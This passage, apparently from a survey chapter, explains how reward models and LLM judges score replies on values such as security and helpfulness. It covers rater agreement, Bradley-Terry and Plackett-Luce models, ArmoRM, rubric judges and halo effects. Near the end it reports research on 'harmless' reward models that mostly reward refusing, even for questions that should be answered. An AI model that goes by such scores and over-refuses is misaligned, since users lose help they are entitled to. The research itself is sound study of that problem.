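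Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. The table shows agreement in the first ratings, after improvements to the process, and after a final round of filtering.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
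| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvement in agreement is real. The team clarified the instructions, for instance on whether coherence should take earlier turns into account, and at least two people reviewed each rating. But the filtering also raises agreement automatically. Suppose three people rate a reply's helpfulness at 0, 3 and 4, and the two extra raters give it 1 and 4. Keeping the three closest ratings leaves 3, 4 and 4, which raises the average from 2.4 to 3.7. The dataset no longer shows that two of the five people thought the reply was poor. Overall, Nvidia and its contractor excluded about half of the ratings they collected.

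Wang and colleagues recognise that raters can differ because of taste as well as error, so they tolerated gaps of up to two points. Strict filtering is easier to defend for correctness than for security or tradition, since a reply's facts are usually either right or wrong. Agreement on coherence may look low partly because few replies were incoherent. The average score was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly every item deserves the same rating.

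### Ratings and rankings from model judges

Language models now supply many of these labels. A model judge is given the definition of a value and rates or ranks texts in place of a person. It can produce millions of judgements cheaply, but different judges often disagree. Epstein and colleagues found that the ratings of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correlated less with individual people's ratings (0.165) than those people's ratings did with one another (0.201). Further training on the average ratings for 600 posts that people had agreed about raised the model's correlation to 0.294. Because averages are free of the quirks in any one person's ratings, a fairer comparison is with the average of the other raters, which correlated with individuals' ratings at 0.260.

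Kim and colleagues tested whether judges become more reliable when they rank texts instead of rating them. They used several language models to score 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value from −10 to 10 by both methods.

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Models disagreed about whether the text supports or opposes the value | 48% | 29% |
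| Mean change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Same direction as ValueNet's label | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Same order as ValueNet's labels for a pair of texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

A variance of 12.6 means that the models' ratings of a typical text had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for ranking. Some of this difference comes from how the ranking scores were calculated rather than from better judgement. They combine many comparisons, and Kim and colleagues put them on a common scale afterwards, which removes any general tendency of a model to give high or low numbers. The last row of the table is a fairer test because changing the scale can't change the order of two texts, and ranking still did better by almost seven percentage points. But ValueNet's labels exclude many of the scenarios that people disagreed about, so both methods may do worse on harder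 texts.

Rankings can also be biased by the order in which texts are shown. Kim and colleagues presented pairs in random order, so an unbiased judge should choose the first text half the time, but several models clearly favoured one position. They also found that, for the same total amount of reading, judges did better when comparing two texts at a time than when ranking five.

### How the Plackett-Luce model turns rankings into intensities

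A ranking only gives an order, so Kim and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model to estimate how far apart the texts are. Each text has an unknown intensity θ. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks the text that most supports the value, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking text i is

exp(θᵢ) / (sum of exp(θ) over the texts that remain)

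Suppose that on security, exp(θ) is 4 for reply C (keep the job), 2 for reply B (a few mild remarks) and 1 for reply A (resign). A judge puts C first with probability 4/7. B then comes second with probability 2/3, so the ranking C, B, A has probability 8/21, or 38%. The reverse order has probability 1/7 × 2/6, or about 5%. If all three intensities were equal, every order would have probability 17%.

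In practice, researchers know the rankings and have to work back to the intensities. With two texts at a time, the model is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose judges compare each pair of replies 30 times. C beats B 20 times, B beats A 20 times, and C beats A 24 times. Strengths of 4 for C, 2 for B and 1 for A fit these results exactly, because they give win rates of 4/6, 2/3 and 4/5. The intensities are the natural logarithms of these strengths, which are 1.39 for C, 0.69 for B and 0 for A.

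As with rewards, only the gaps between intensities matter, so the model doesn't determine where zero lies. Kim and colleagues subtract the average and then scale the scores so that the most extreme text gets 10 or −10. In this example, C gets 10, B gets 0 and A gets −10. If D had replaced A in the set, B would have come last and could have scored −10 with the same wording.

A large and varied set of texts greatly reduces this problem. For their database of value intensities, Kim and colleagues gathered up to 10,000 texts for each of 32 values, with roughly equal numbers for and against the value. Five models compared the texts in pairs, and each text was the focus of about 30 comparisons. Seven models then checked the scores. If at least two judged a score implausible, people reviewed it, and the final score was the average of the model's score and the people's.

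To score a new reply, a judge ranks it among five texts from the database whose known scores are spread across the scale. After three such rankings, researchers estimate the new reply's intensity, keeping the five known scores fixed. Zero still means roughly average for the database, which may not be where a person would say support turns into opposition. Kim and colleagues also fit each value separately, so a 5 on security doesn't represent the same amount as a 5 on self-direction, which matters to anyone who wants to add the scores together.

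Twenty-five people provided 2,000 ratings and 1,500 comparisons and rankings to test the database scores. These scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for ratings by single models. When judging which of two texts better expressed a value, people agreed with the database 85.3% of the time. When they disagreed, the two texts' scores were usually closer together.

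### Whose judgements count

Users who care little about security can give it a low weight, but weights cannot resolve disagreement about which replies promote security. Two people may care about it equally, yet one thinks that a salaried job provides it and the other, who has lost two such jobs, thinks that owning a business does. A single security score will be wrong for at least one of them, whatever weights they choose.

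Researchers therefore have to say whose judgements a score is meant to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), distinguishes whole populations, countries or regions, and smaller groups within them. Its hypothetical example shows why a good match at one level can be misleading. The table gives the probability that a member of each of two equal-sized groups chooses option A, along with a model's prediction.

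| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model matches the population average exactly but is wrong by 0.6 about each group, so a developer who checked only the average would find no error. If option A is the judgement that keeping the job promotes security, the model predicts the opposite of each group's view on whether it does.

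Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and don't report finding such a case. Smaller differences between groups do occur. Epstein and colleagues found that Republicans were more likely than others to see self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, humility or care for nature in a post. A scorer trained on a sample with more Republicans would probably give the same texts higher scores on those values.

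Checking for such errors requires knowing who the raters are and having enough of them in each group. Four labels per scenario, as in ValueNet, or three per reply, as in HelpSteer2, are far too few to show how groups differ on a particular text. Researchers can pool ratings from many texts to find general tendencies, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that estimates become less certain as groups get smaller. A group such as older religious women may include very few raters.

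It is harder to tell whose views the scores reflect when language models do the judging. The raters for HelpSteer2 and for Epstein and colleagues were all in the United States, a narrow but known population. When seven language models vote on whether a text supports tradition, the result doesn't represent any particular group of people. Kim and colleagues compared their database with the judgements of 25 evaluators. The comparison is useful evidence that the scores are sensible, but 25 people are too few to show whose view of tradition the scores reflect.

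One remedy is to keep every rater's answer, not just the majority's, along with some information about the rater. Researchers can then train a scorer on the average answer, on one group's answers or, as Epstein and colleagues did, on how a particular person tends to see things.

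## Learning a scoring function for each value

A scoring function for several values can take four main forms, which differ in cost and in how easily a developer can add another value.

| Design | Work needed to score one reply on ten values | To add an eleventh value |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each value | One run of each of ten models | Train another model |
| One model told which value to score | Ten runs of the same model | Train it further on examples for the new value |
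| One model with an output for each value | One run | Fit another output to examples for the new value |
| A general-purpose language model acting as judge | Usually ten runs, each with a longer input | Write a definition |

Separate models are easy to manage because researchers can retrain one without affecting the others, but each model can learn only from its own examples. ValueNet has 16,030 training examples, or about 1,600 per value. Much of what a model has to learn about everyday English is the same for security as for tradition, and a shared model can learn this from all the examples. A model with ten outputs also needs fewer runs. It can score 100 replies on ten values in 100 runs, while a model that produces one score per run needs 1,000.

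### Two training losses

Training a scorer means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. When people have given ratings, the usual loss is the squared error, where s is the predicted score and r is the rating:

loss = (s − r)²

When people have compared pairs, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people made:

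loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)))

Here s₁ is the score of the chosen reply and s₂ that of the other. Suppose raters scored reply C (keep the job) 0.9 on security and reply A (resign) −0.8, and also chose C when they compared the two. The table gives both losses for four possible scorers.

| Scorer | Score for C | Score for A | Mean squared error | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.17 |
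| Cautious | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Cautious, plus 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 9.86 | 0.40 |
| Exaggerated | 5 | −5 | 17.2 | 0.00005 |

Squared error treats a rating of 0.9 as meaning the same thing from every rater, and the step from 0 to 0.5 as equal to the step from 0.5 to 1. The score that minimises squared error is the raters' average. If half the raters label a reply 1 on security and the other half label it −1, the scorer learns to give it 0, the same as a reply that everybody considers irrelevant to security.

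The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two replies' scores, so adding 3 to both leaves it unchanged. If every rater chooses the same reply, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If only 80% choose it, the gap that minimizes the loss is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A large gap therefore means that raters consistently choose one reply, not necessarily that it is much better. For example, if everyone agrees that adding one safety tip makes a reply slightly better on security, training will push the two scores far apart. Scorers trained this way for different values can also end up with different ranges, so a developer would have to rescale the scores before adding them.

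### ValueNet's scorer

Qiu and colleagues used one shared model for all the values, with the value to score given as part of the input. They started from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and tried several similar models. To score "resign and start the business" on security, the model takes a start marker, a token that stands for security, and then the sentence, and returns one number. Replacing the security token with the one for self-direction produces the self-direction score, so a full score vector takes ten passes, which they ran as a batch. The value tokens are new to the model and come without definitions, so the model learns what "security" covers from the labelled examples.

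The target labels are 1, 0 and −1, and Qiu and colleagues trained most of the models with squared error. They limited the output to between −1 and 1 with what they call a sigmoid function. An ordinary sigmoid gives numbers between 0 and 1, so they presumably rescaled it, for example by doubling the result and subtracting 1. They trained one model, BART, to choose among three classes instead. To calculate the accuracy of the others, they rounded each score to the nearest whole number, so scores between −0.5 and 0.5 count as "unrelated".

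| Model | Accuracy | Mean squared error | F1, opposes | F1, unrelated | F1, promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 58% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 61% | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DistilBERT | 60% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 55% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| BART | 67% | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

These results are fairly weak. The paper's detailed figures imply that about half the test scenarios have the label −1, so a program that always answered "opposes" would be right about half the time. BERT is only three percentage points ahead of fastText, an older method that largely ignores word order. People do better than both. At least three of the four workers agreed on every scenario in the dataset, so the average worker matches the final label at least 75% of the time.

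BART's accuracy is the highest, but its F1 score of zero for scenarios that oppose a value can't be right. It would mean that BART never correctly recognised such a scenario, and if half the scenarios have that label, its accuracy could not be above about 50%. The most likely explanation is that the three classes shifted by one column when the researchers calculated the results. In that case, 0.76 is BART's score for "opposes", 0.54 is its score for "unrelated", and the score for "promotes" is missing. BART would then be the best of the five at sorting scenarios into classes, as its accuracy suggests.

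BERT has a different problem, identifying only 39% of the scenarios that promote a value. Squared error makes this more likely because a middling score minimizes the expected error when the label is uncertain, and rounding turns 0.4 into "unrelated". The unrounded scores are more useful than the accuracy suggests. Their mean squared error is 0.39, compared with roughly 0.64 for always giving the average label. A developer can use them to rank replies, since 0.4 still ranks above −0.3.

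Accuracy also varied widely between values. BERT was right 82% of the time on conformity and 68% on benevolence, but only 52% on security, 45% on self-direction and 35% on power, which is about what random guessing would achieve with three possible answers. Some of this variation may come from the labels, because a value is easier to score if most of its scenarios have the same label. Still, security and self-direction are the two values that matter most in the resignation example. If BERT's errors on them were independent, it would get both right for fewer than one reply in four.

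Changing the training data didn't solve the problem. When Qiu and colleagues removed some of the benevolence examples to balance the dataset, accuracy on benevolence fell to 58%. When they added the disputed scenarios with the label "unrelated", BERT identified 28% of the scenarios that promote a value, even fewer than before.

### ArmoRM and scorers with several outputs

Most later scorers for chat assistants produce all their scores in a single pass. An influential example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted to keep the detail in people's ratings. Before training, developers often convert ratings into pairs that record only which of two replies was rated higher, so replies rated 1 and 5 look the same as replies rated 2 and 3.

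ArmoRM has nineteen dimensions from eight datasets, including helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability. The datasets use different scales, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues converted all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar dimensions separate. For example, paid annotators in the United States rated helpfulness in one dataset, while GPT-4 rated it in another with different instructions, so the two sets of ratings could measure different qualities. No reply has ratings on all nineteen dimensions, so the training loss skips the missing ones.

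The scorer works in four steps:

1. An existing reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, φ(x, y), as in Luo and colleagues' method. Wang, Xiong and colleagues freeze this base model, meaning that they leave it unchanged throughout.
2. Each dimension has its own list of weights, wᵢ, and its score is sᵢ = wᵢ · φ(x, y). Fitting these weights is ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a standard processor.
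3. They subtract part of the verbosity score from every other score: sᵢ′ = sᵢ − λᵢ × s(verbosity).
4. A small network looks at the prompt and assigns each dimension a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

The third step corrects for length, because most of the scores rose with it. Suppose a long reply to the career question gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity, and a short one gets 0.7 and 0.4. If λ is 0.5, the adjusted helpfulness scores are 0.35 and 0.50, so the short reply now scores higher. Wang, Xiong and colleagues choose each λ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. The subtraction also penalises long replies that are more helpful because they contain more information.

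The weights in the fourth step depend on the prompt because different questions call for different qualities. Safety should count heavily when somebody asks about explosives, and very little when they ask for help with algebra. The network learns the weights from about a million pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The weights don't depend on who is asking, so two users who type the same question about resigning get the same weights, even if one cares far more about security.

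ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. It improved most on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8), and did slightly worse on ordinary chat. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues added new ratings, a million pairs, the verbosity correction and the prompt-dependent weights all at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from having separate scores.

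A more recent experiment comes closer to answering that. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five outputs on a frozen base model's internal features, one each for accuracy, following instructions, clarity, coverage and faithfulness to the context. Two language models supplied the ratings. For comparison, they trained a single output on the same features to predict the average of the five ratings. The table gives the average result across four tests and two model sizes.

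| Scorer | Average result |
|---|---|
| Base model trained on pairs only | 61.9% |
| One output, trained on the average of the five ratings | 66.4% |
| Five outputs, averaged afterwards | 67.0% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra ratings and features. Separating the dimensions added only about 0.6 points, and just 0.2 points for the smaller model. Separate scores didn't make the overall judgement any worse, though, so they remain an option for anyone who wants them for other reasons.

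ArmoRM does poorly on the newer *RubricBench*, which includes many pairs in which the worse reply is longer, better formatted or more confident. It chose correctly 50.3% of the time, about the same as chance. Removing the average effect of verbosity evidently didn't stop other kinds of polish from inflating its scores.

### Training on pairs and ratings together

Ratings on several dimensions are much scarcer than preference pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated replies, while collections of pairs can contain hundreds of thousands. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed training one model on both. The model has one output for overall preference and another for each attribute, all calculated from the same φ(x, y). The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs plus the squared error on the ratings. Unlike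 in ArmoRM, training also changes the base model, so what it learns from one kind of data can affect the scores trained on the other. The pairs and the ratings don't have to cover the same prompts.

Zhang and colleagues argue that each kind of data makes up for a weakness in the other. Pairs are plentiful but show only which reply was preferred, so a scorer can learn shortcuts such as rewarding repetitive or formulaic text. Training on ratings makes the base model represent specific qualities, so it is less likely to learn those shortcuts. Training on pairs teaches it to tell good replies from bad ones in general, which helps when there are few ratings.

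They also offer a mathematical argument. Under certain conditions, once training has converged, the average attribute score can't fall below a line set by the overall score:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

Here c and ε are constants that don't depend on the reply. A reply with a high overall score should therefore have reasonably good attributes on average, though any one attribute could still be very poor. Even this guarantee may be weak, because the conditions allow c to be zero and ε to be large. The proof also assumes that the features that make people choose a reply tend to go with a higher total of attribute ratings. This is plausible for helpfulness and correctness, but much less obvious for Schwartz's values. People who prefer the advice to resign have no reason to prefer replies with a higher average across self-direction, security, tradition and the other seven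 values.

The measured gains were large. The table compares models trained only on ratings with jointly trained models, using the average attribute score to choose between replies. RM-Bench tests whether a scorer can detect small differences in content when length and formatting also vary.

| Base model | Pairs added | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
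|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |

The rows with 40,000 pairs used ratings from HelpSteer2. The others used a larger set of ratings by GPT models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of having more pairs. The biggest gains were 13.9 points on RewardBench and 12.4 on RM-Bench. Adding ratings also raised the Gemma model's overall-preference score on RewardBench, from 64.2 to 71.0 with the smaller set of pairs and from 68.2 to 72.8 with the larger one.

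The paper's abstract also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat one with 70 billion, but the scores were 89.0 and 88.8. A more impressive result is that the paper's 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's average on RewardBench using about 20,000 rated examples, while ArmoRM used 585,000.

These tests check whether the average attribute score picks the better reply overall, but not whether each score measures its own attribute, such as coherence. Joint training could have improved the results by making every attribute score reflect general preference more, which would make the individual scores less useful.

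*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also combines pairs and ratings in one model, skipping unlabelled dimensions as ArmoRM does. It learns a probability distribution over the scores instead of a single estimate. In principle, this could distinguish a reply that divides raters from one that everybody rates near the middle, which a model trained only with squared error cannot do.

### Judges that work from examples

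A model judge needs only a written definition of a value, so it is the easiest design to extend, but its scores depend on how it interprets the definition. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to make the scale clearer by including examples, a method they call few-shot comparative regression.

For each attribute, the judge receives a definition, an explanation of the scale and all the candidate replies to a question. It also receives five similar questions with scored replies, chosen to cover every level of the scale. The judge writes a short reason and a score for each candidate. A separate calculation then selects the reply whose scores are closest to a target profile.

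Adams and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2's five attributes and on a dataset of chatbot replies labelled for the five moral foundations and a sixth, liberty. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the reply whose human labels were closest to the target. Every HelpSteer2 prompt has two replies, so random guessing would be right half the time on that dataset.

With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the method was right 55% to 56% of the time across all possible targets. Scoring each reply alone, without examples, gave 53% to 55%, so the comparisons and examples helped only a little. Averaging five attempts brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 58% on moral foundations and 59% on HelpSteer2, on a smaller sample of targets. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 68% on HelpSteer2 but only 59% on moral foundations.

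A more capable judge was much better at recognising qualities such as correctness and verbosity, but hardly any better at recognising the moral values of care or authority. Noise in the moral labels may explain part of this, since each reply had only three annotators. Current models are far stronger than these judges, but no judge can match noisy labels perfectly.

The method did better than describing the target to the model and asking it to choose. When asked directly, the 70-billion-parameter model was right only 57% of the time on HelpSteer2. A developer can also reuse the scores by comparing them with a new user's target, without running the judge again. The main drawback is that the method is slow, because each attribute needs its own long prompt.

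### Judges that work from rubrics

A rubric breaks a broad quality into specific criteria. For security, one criterion might be "the reply asks how long the user's savings would last". The judge usually answers yes or no to each, and the dimension's score can be the share of criteria the reply meets. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) prompts the judge to consider only the given criterion and ignore its own opinions.

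Model judges can agree closely with people when the criteria are concrete. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests AI systems on designing software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 verdicts. A single model verdict agreed with a reviewer about as often, 89.9% of the time. Agreement between the judge and three experts was lower on the open-ended legal tasks in *LexRubric* (2026), at 79.4%, with a kappa of 0.59. The two studies used different judges and rubrics, so the subject matter may not fully explain the gap. But applying a criterion like "promotes the user's security" is probably more like legal judgement than like checking a specification.

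Judges can also be very consistent. In *Rubricon* (2026), eight runs of GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of criteria, though the runs could share the same mistakes, as with GPT-4's labels for FULCRA. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found a good deal of noise even in leading models' verdicts on research reports and coding work. It also found that checking several criteria in one run saved money but made the verdicts less accurate.

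One way to reduce disagreement between judges is to rewrite the unclear parts of the rubric. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. They identified the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, had one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify them, and compared the new scores with existing human ratings. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

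On news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, while agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Clarifying randomly chosen criteria instead produced almost none of this increase, so the method did find the wording that divided the judges. The judges had settled on a shared interpretation, but it was no closer to the experts'. On chatbot replies scored for six separate qualities, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The judges' average scores already correlated fairly well with people's on those replies, at roughly 0.74. A developer who sees five judges agree about security should still check their scores against some human ratings.

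The choice of criteria is another weak point. On RubricBench, judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the better reply about 58% of the time. Rubrics written by people raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points. The judges could apply good criteria but often left them out of their own rubrics, especially when a requirement was implicit. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest, even if the user doesn't mention them.

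Even rubrics written by experts can miss differences in quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, with three versions of each that were meant to differ in quality. Some assessments used detailed rubrics written by legal experts, and others compared two versions directly. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. Model judges showed the same pattern.

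The difference is smaller for individual judgements than those correlations suggest. Individual comparisons favoured the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. The researchers created the quality differences through prompting, which may have changed things that a lawyer notices but the rubric doesn't cover. The study concerns overall quality, so it doesn't show that rubrics fail on single values. But it suggests that a developer should try asking which of two replies better promotes a value such as security before writing a long checklist.

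A scorer can also choose the reply people prefer while applying poor criteria. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, used reinforcement learning to improve a model that writes rubrics. Its rubrics became better at predicting which reply people preferred but less faithful to the task. They also found that training with a more accurate scorer didn't always produce a better dialogue model. A benchmark of preferred replies is therefore not enough to choose a scorer for a value such as security or self-direction.

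Judges are cheap for occasional use. Han and Kim paid about $237 for nearly 130,000 judgements, less than a fifth of a cent each. At that rate, scoring a million replies on ten values would cost around $18,000, and the delay could be a bigger problem than the price. One solution is to have judges rate a sample of replies and train a scorer with several outputs on their ratings, as Wang, Wu and colleagues did with 20,000 replies. Their scorers completed four tests 18 and 21 times faster than judges of the same size using a written rubric. The scorers will also learn any mistakes the judges make consistently, so a developer needs human ratings to find them.

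## Whether the learned scores measure different things

A scorer can have one output labelled "helpfulness" and another labelled "correctness", yet give almost the same number for both. The usual training methods don't prevent this. For example, every output in Zhang and colleagues' joint model is a weighted sum of the same internal features, so two outputs that learn similar weights will rank replies in nearly the same order. If a user then asked for more of one quality and less of the other, the two instructions would cancel out.

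### What makes two scores distinct

Two value scores measure different things if they meet three requirements:

1. They can disagree about the same text.
2. Each predicts people's judgements on its own dimension better than the other score does.
3. Changing a text on one dimension mainly moves the score for that dimension.

Disagreement between scores is the easiest property to achieve, since adding random noise to one score is enough, but it doesn't establish that the scores measure different things. If the security score were always the self-direction score with its sign reversed, the two would disagree constantly, but the second would add no information. Uncorrelated scores may also fail to match human concepts, as the uncorrelated components in Luo and colleagues' decomposed reward models showed.

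Checking the predictions requires human ratings on both dimensions, and for some pairs those ratings are highly correlated. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.943 between people's ratings of helpfulness and correctness, so one rating accounts for about 89% of the variance in the other. A scorer that copied its helpfulness score into the correctness output would therefore look very accurate. To detect this, a developer would have to test the scorer on the few replies that people rated as correct but unhelpful, or the reverse.

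A more direct test is to edit a text and see how its scores change. If the advice "keep the job" becomes "keep the job and build the business at weekends", the self-direction score should rise a good deal and the security score should change much less. Rewording the advice without changing its meaning should change neither score.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran this kind of test on seven model judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style. Others made it overreach, and human annotators confirmed which way the correct verdict should move. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. These figures depend on the cut-off between verdicts, and a looser one would detect more real changes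 but also produce more false alarms. Most tests of judges measure only stability, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would get a perfect score.

The judges were also about 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it sounded more certain. Earlier researchers had treated both as "overclaiming", so a single label can combine two separate dimensions.

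### The halo effect

Raters can cause separate scores to measure much the same thing. A rater who likes a reply may mark it up on every quality, even those on which it is ordinary. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human ratings back to 1920. A scorer trained on such ratings will learn to reward general appeal in every score.

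Scores can also rise together because replies that are good in one way really tend to be good in others. A writer who understands a subject is more likely to get the facts right and to explain them clearly. The table shows how one rater might score four replies from 0 to 4 on correctness and clarity, and gives two explanations for the same ratings.

| Reply | Ratings (correctness, clarity) | True qualities, if there is a halo | True qualities, if there is none |
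|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| F | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| G | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| H | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.6. Under the halo explanation, the true qualities are uncorrelated, but the rater liked E best and added a point to both its ratings, and liked H least and took a point off both. Without a halo, the true correlation is 0.6. Both explanations fit the ratings exactly, so the correlation alone can't show which is right. Correcting a factual error in H and changing nothing else would help distinguish them. If the rater then also finds H clearer, there is probably a halo.

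The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is ambiguous in the same way. The same people rated all five qualities of a reply, so a halo effect is possible, but a wrong answer is also seldom helpful. Coherence had a correlation of only 0.498 with helpfulness, which suggests that the raters weren't just giving a reply they liked high scores on everything, although the shortage of incoherent replies would lower that correlation anyway. ValueNet's workers each judged a single value, so one person's liking for a scenario couldn't affect its scores on several values.

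Language models used as judges can also show halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark student essays in Portuguese and English. The study used a statistical model to estimate the expected mark from the essay's quality, the judge's harshness and the criterion's difficulty. Halo is the correlation that remains between a judge's marks on different criteria once the expected marks are subtracted. An initial comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained people, but the two groups had marked different essays under different marking schemes. When both marked the same essays, no model had more halo than the worse of the human raters.

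Asking for each mark in a separate call halved the halo, which is a strong reason to have a model judge score one value at a time, even though this takes more calls. Separate calls wouldn't remove a halo that comes from the reply itself, for instance if confident prose leads a judge to give higher marks for every quality.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness inside reward models

Researchers can also look inside a scorer to see whether it handles two values separately. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from six small language models, each on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The table gives their average accuracy on a test designed to catch excessive caution, separately for questions that a chatbot should refuse and questions that it should answer.

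| Reward model | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmless | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The helpful and harmless models give nearly opposite scores. Both may largely be measuring whether a reply complies with the request, with the helpful model scoring compliance higher and the harmless model scoring it lower. If so, the "harmlessness" score would be of little use for telling a harmful answer from a safe one.

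A neuron is a small unit of the network whose activity is a single number. To find the neurons behind these scores, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over texts about the model's own aim and selected the most active tenth in each model. They then switched those neurons off by setting their activity to zero.

The harmless models' accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on safety tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpful models' accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 on safety tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for each aim also hinder the other.

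A simpler explanation for many of the results is that switching off the selected neurons made the models' scores noisier. On every safety test, high accuracies fell and low ones rose. The harmless models, for instance, got 27 points worse on questions that a chatbot should refuse and 27 points better on those it should answer. If a model is wrong 94% of the time, noisier scores will improve its accuracy. The selected neurons clearly matter, since switching off random ones did less, but the improvements on the opposite aim don't show that the neurons were suppressing it.

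About half of the neurons selected for either the helpful or the harmless model were selected for both. Choosing neurons at random, with the same proportion from each layer, gave an overlap of 30%. This is a rather weak comparison because both models started from the same network, and a neuron that is active on any kind of text would be selected for both whatever the two aims were. Comparing the selected neurons with those most active on unrelated text would have been more informative.

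The researchers then switched off different groups of neurons in the mixed models:

| Neurons switched off | Change on safety tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmless only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpful only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

If half of the combined neurons are shared, the shared group is about twice as large as each of the other groups, but that alone wouldn't explain a difference this large.

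The researchers tested whether the shared neurons serve both aims in the same way by copying those neurons' activity from each single-aim model into the mixed one. They gave a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on safety tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, which supports their view that the two aims compete for the same neurons. There was hardly any effect on helpfulness tests, where the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

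The experiment shows that giving a dimension its own training data, and even its own model, doesn't guarantee separate internal workings. It doesn't show how a scorer with two outputs would behave, because even the mixed models had only one.

### ArmoRM compared with a single-score model

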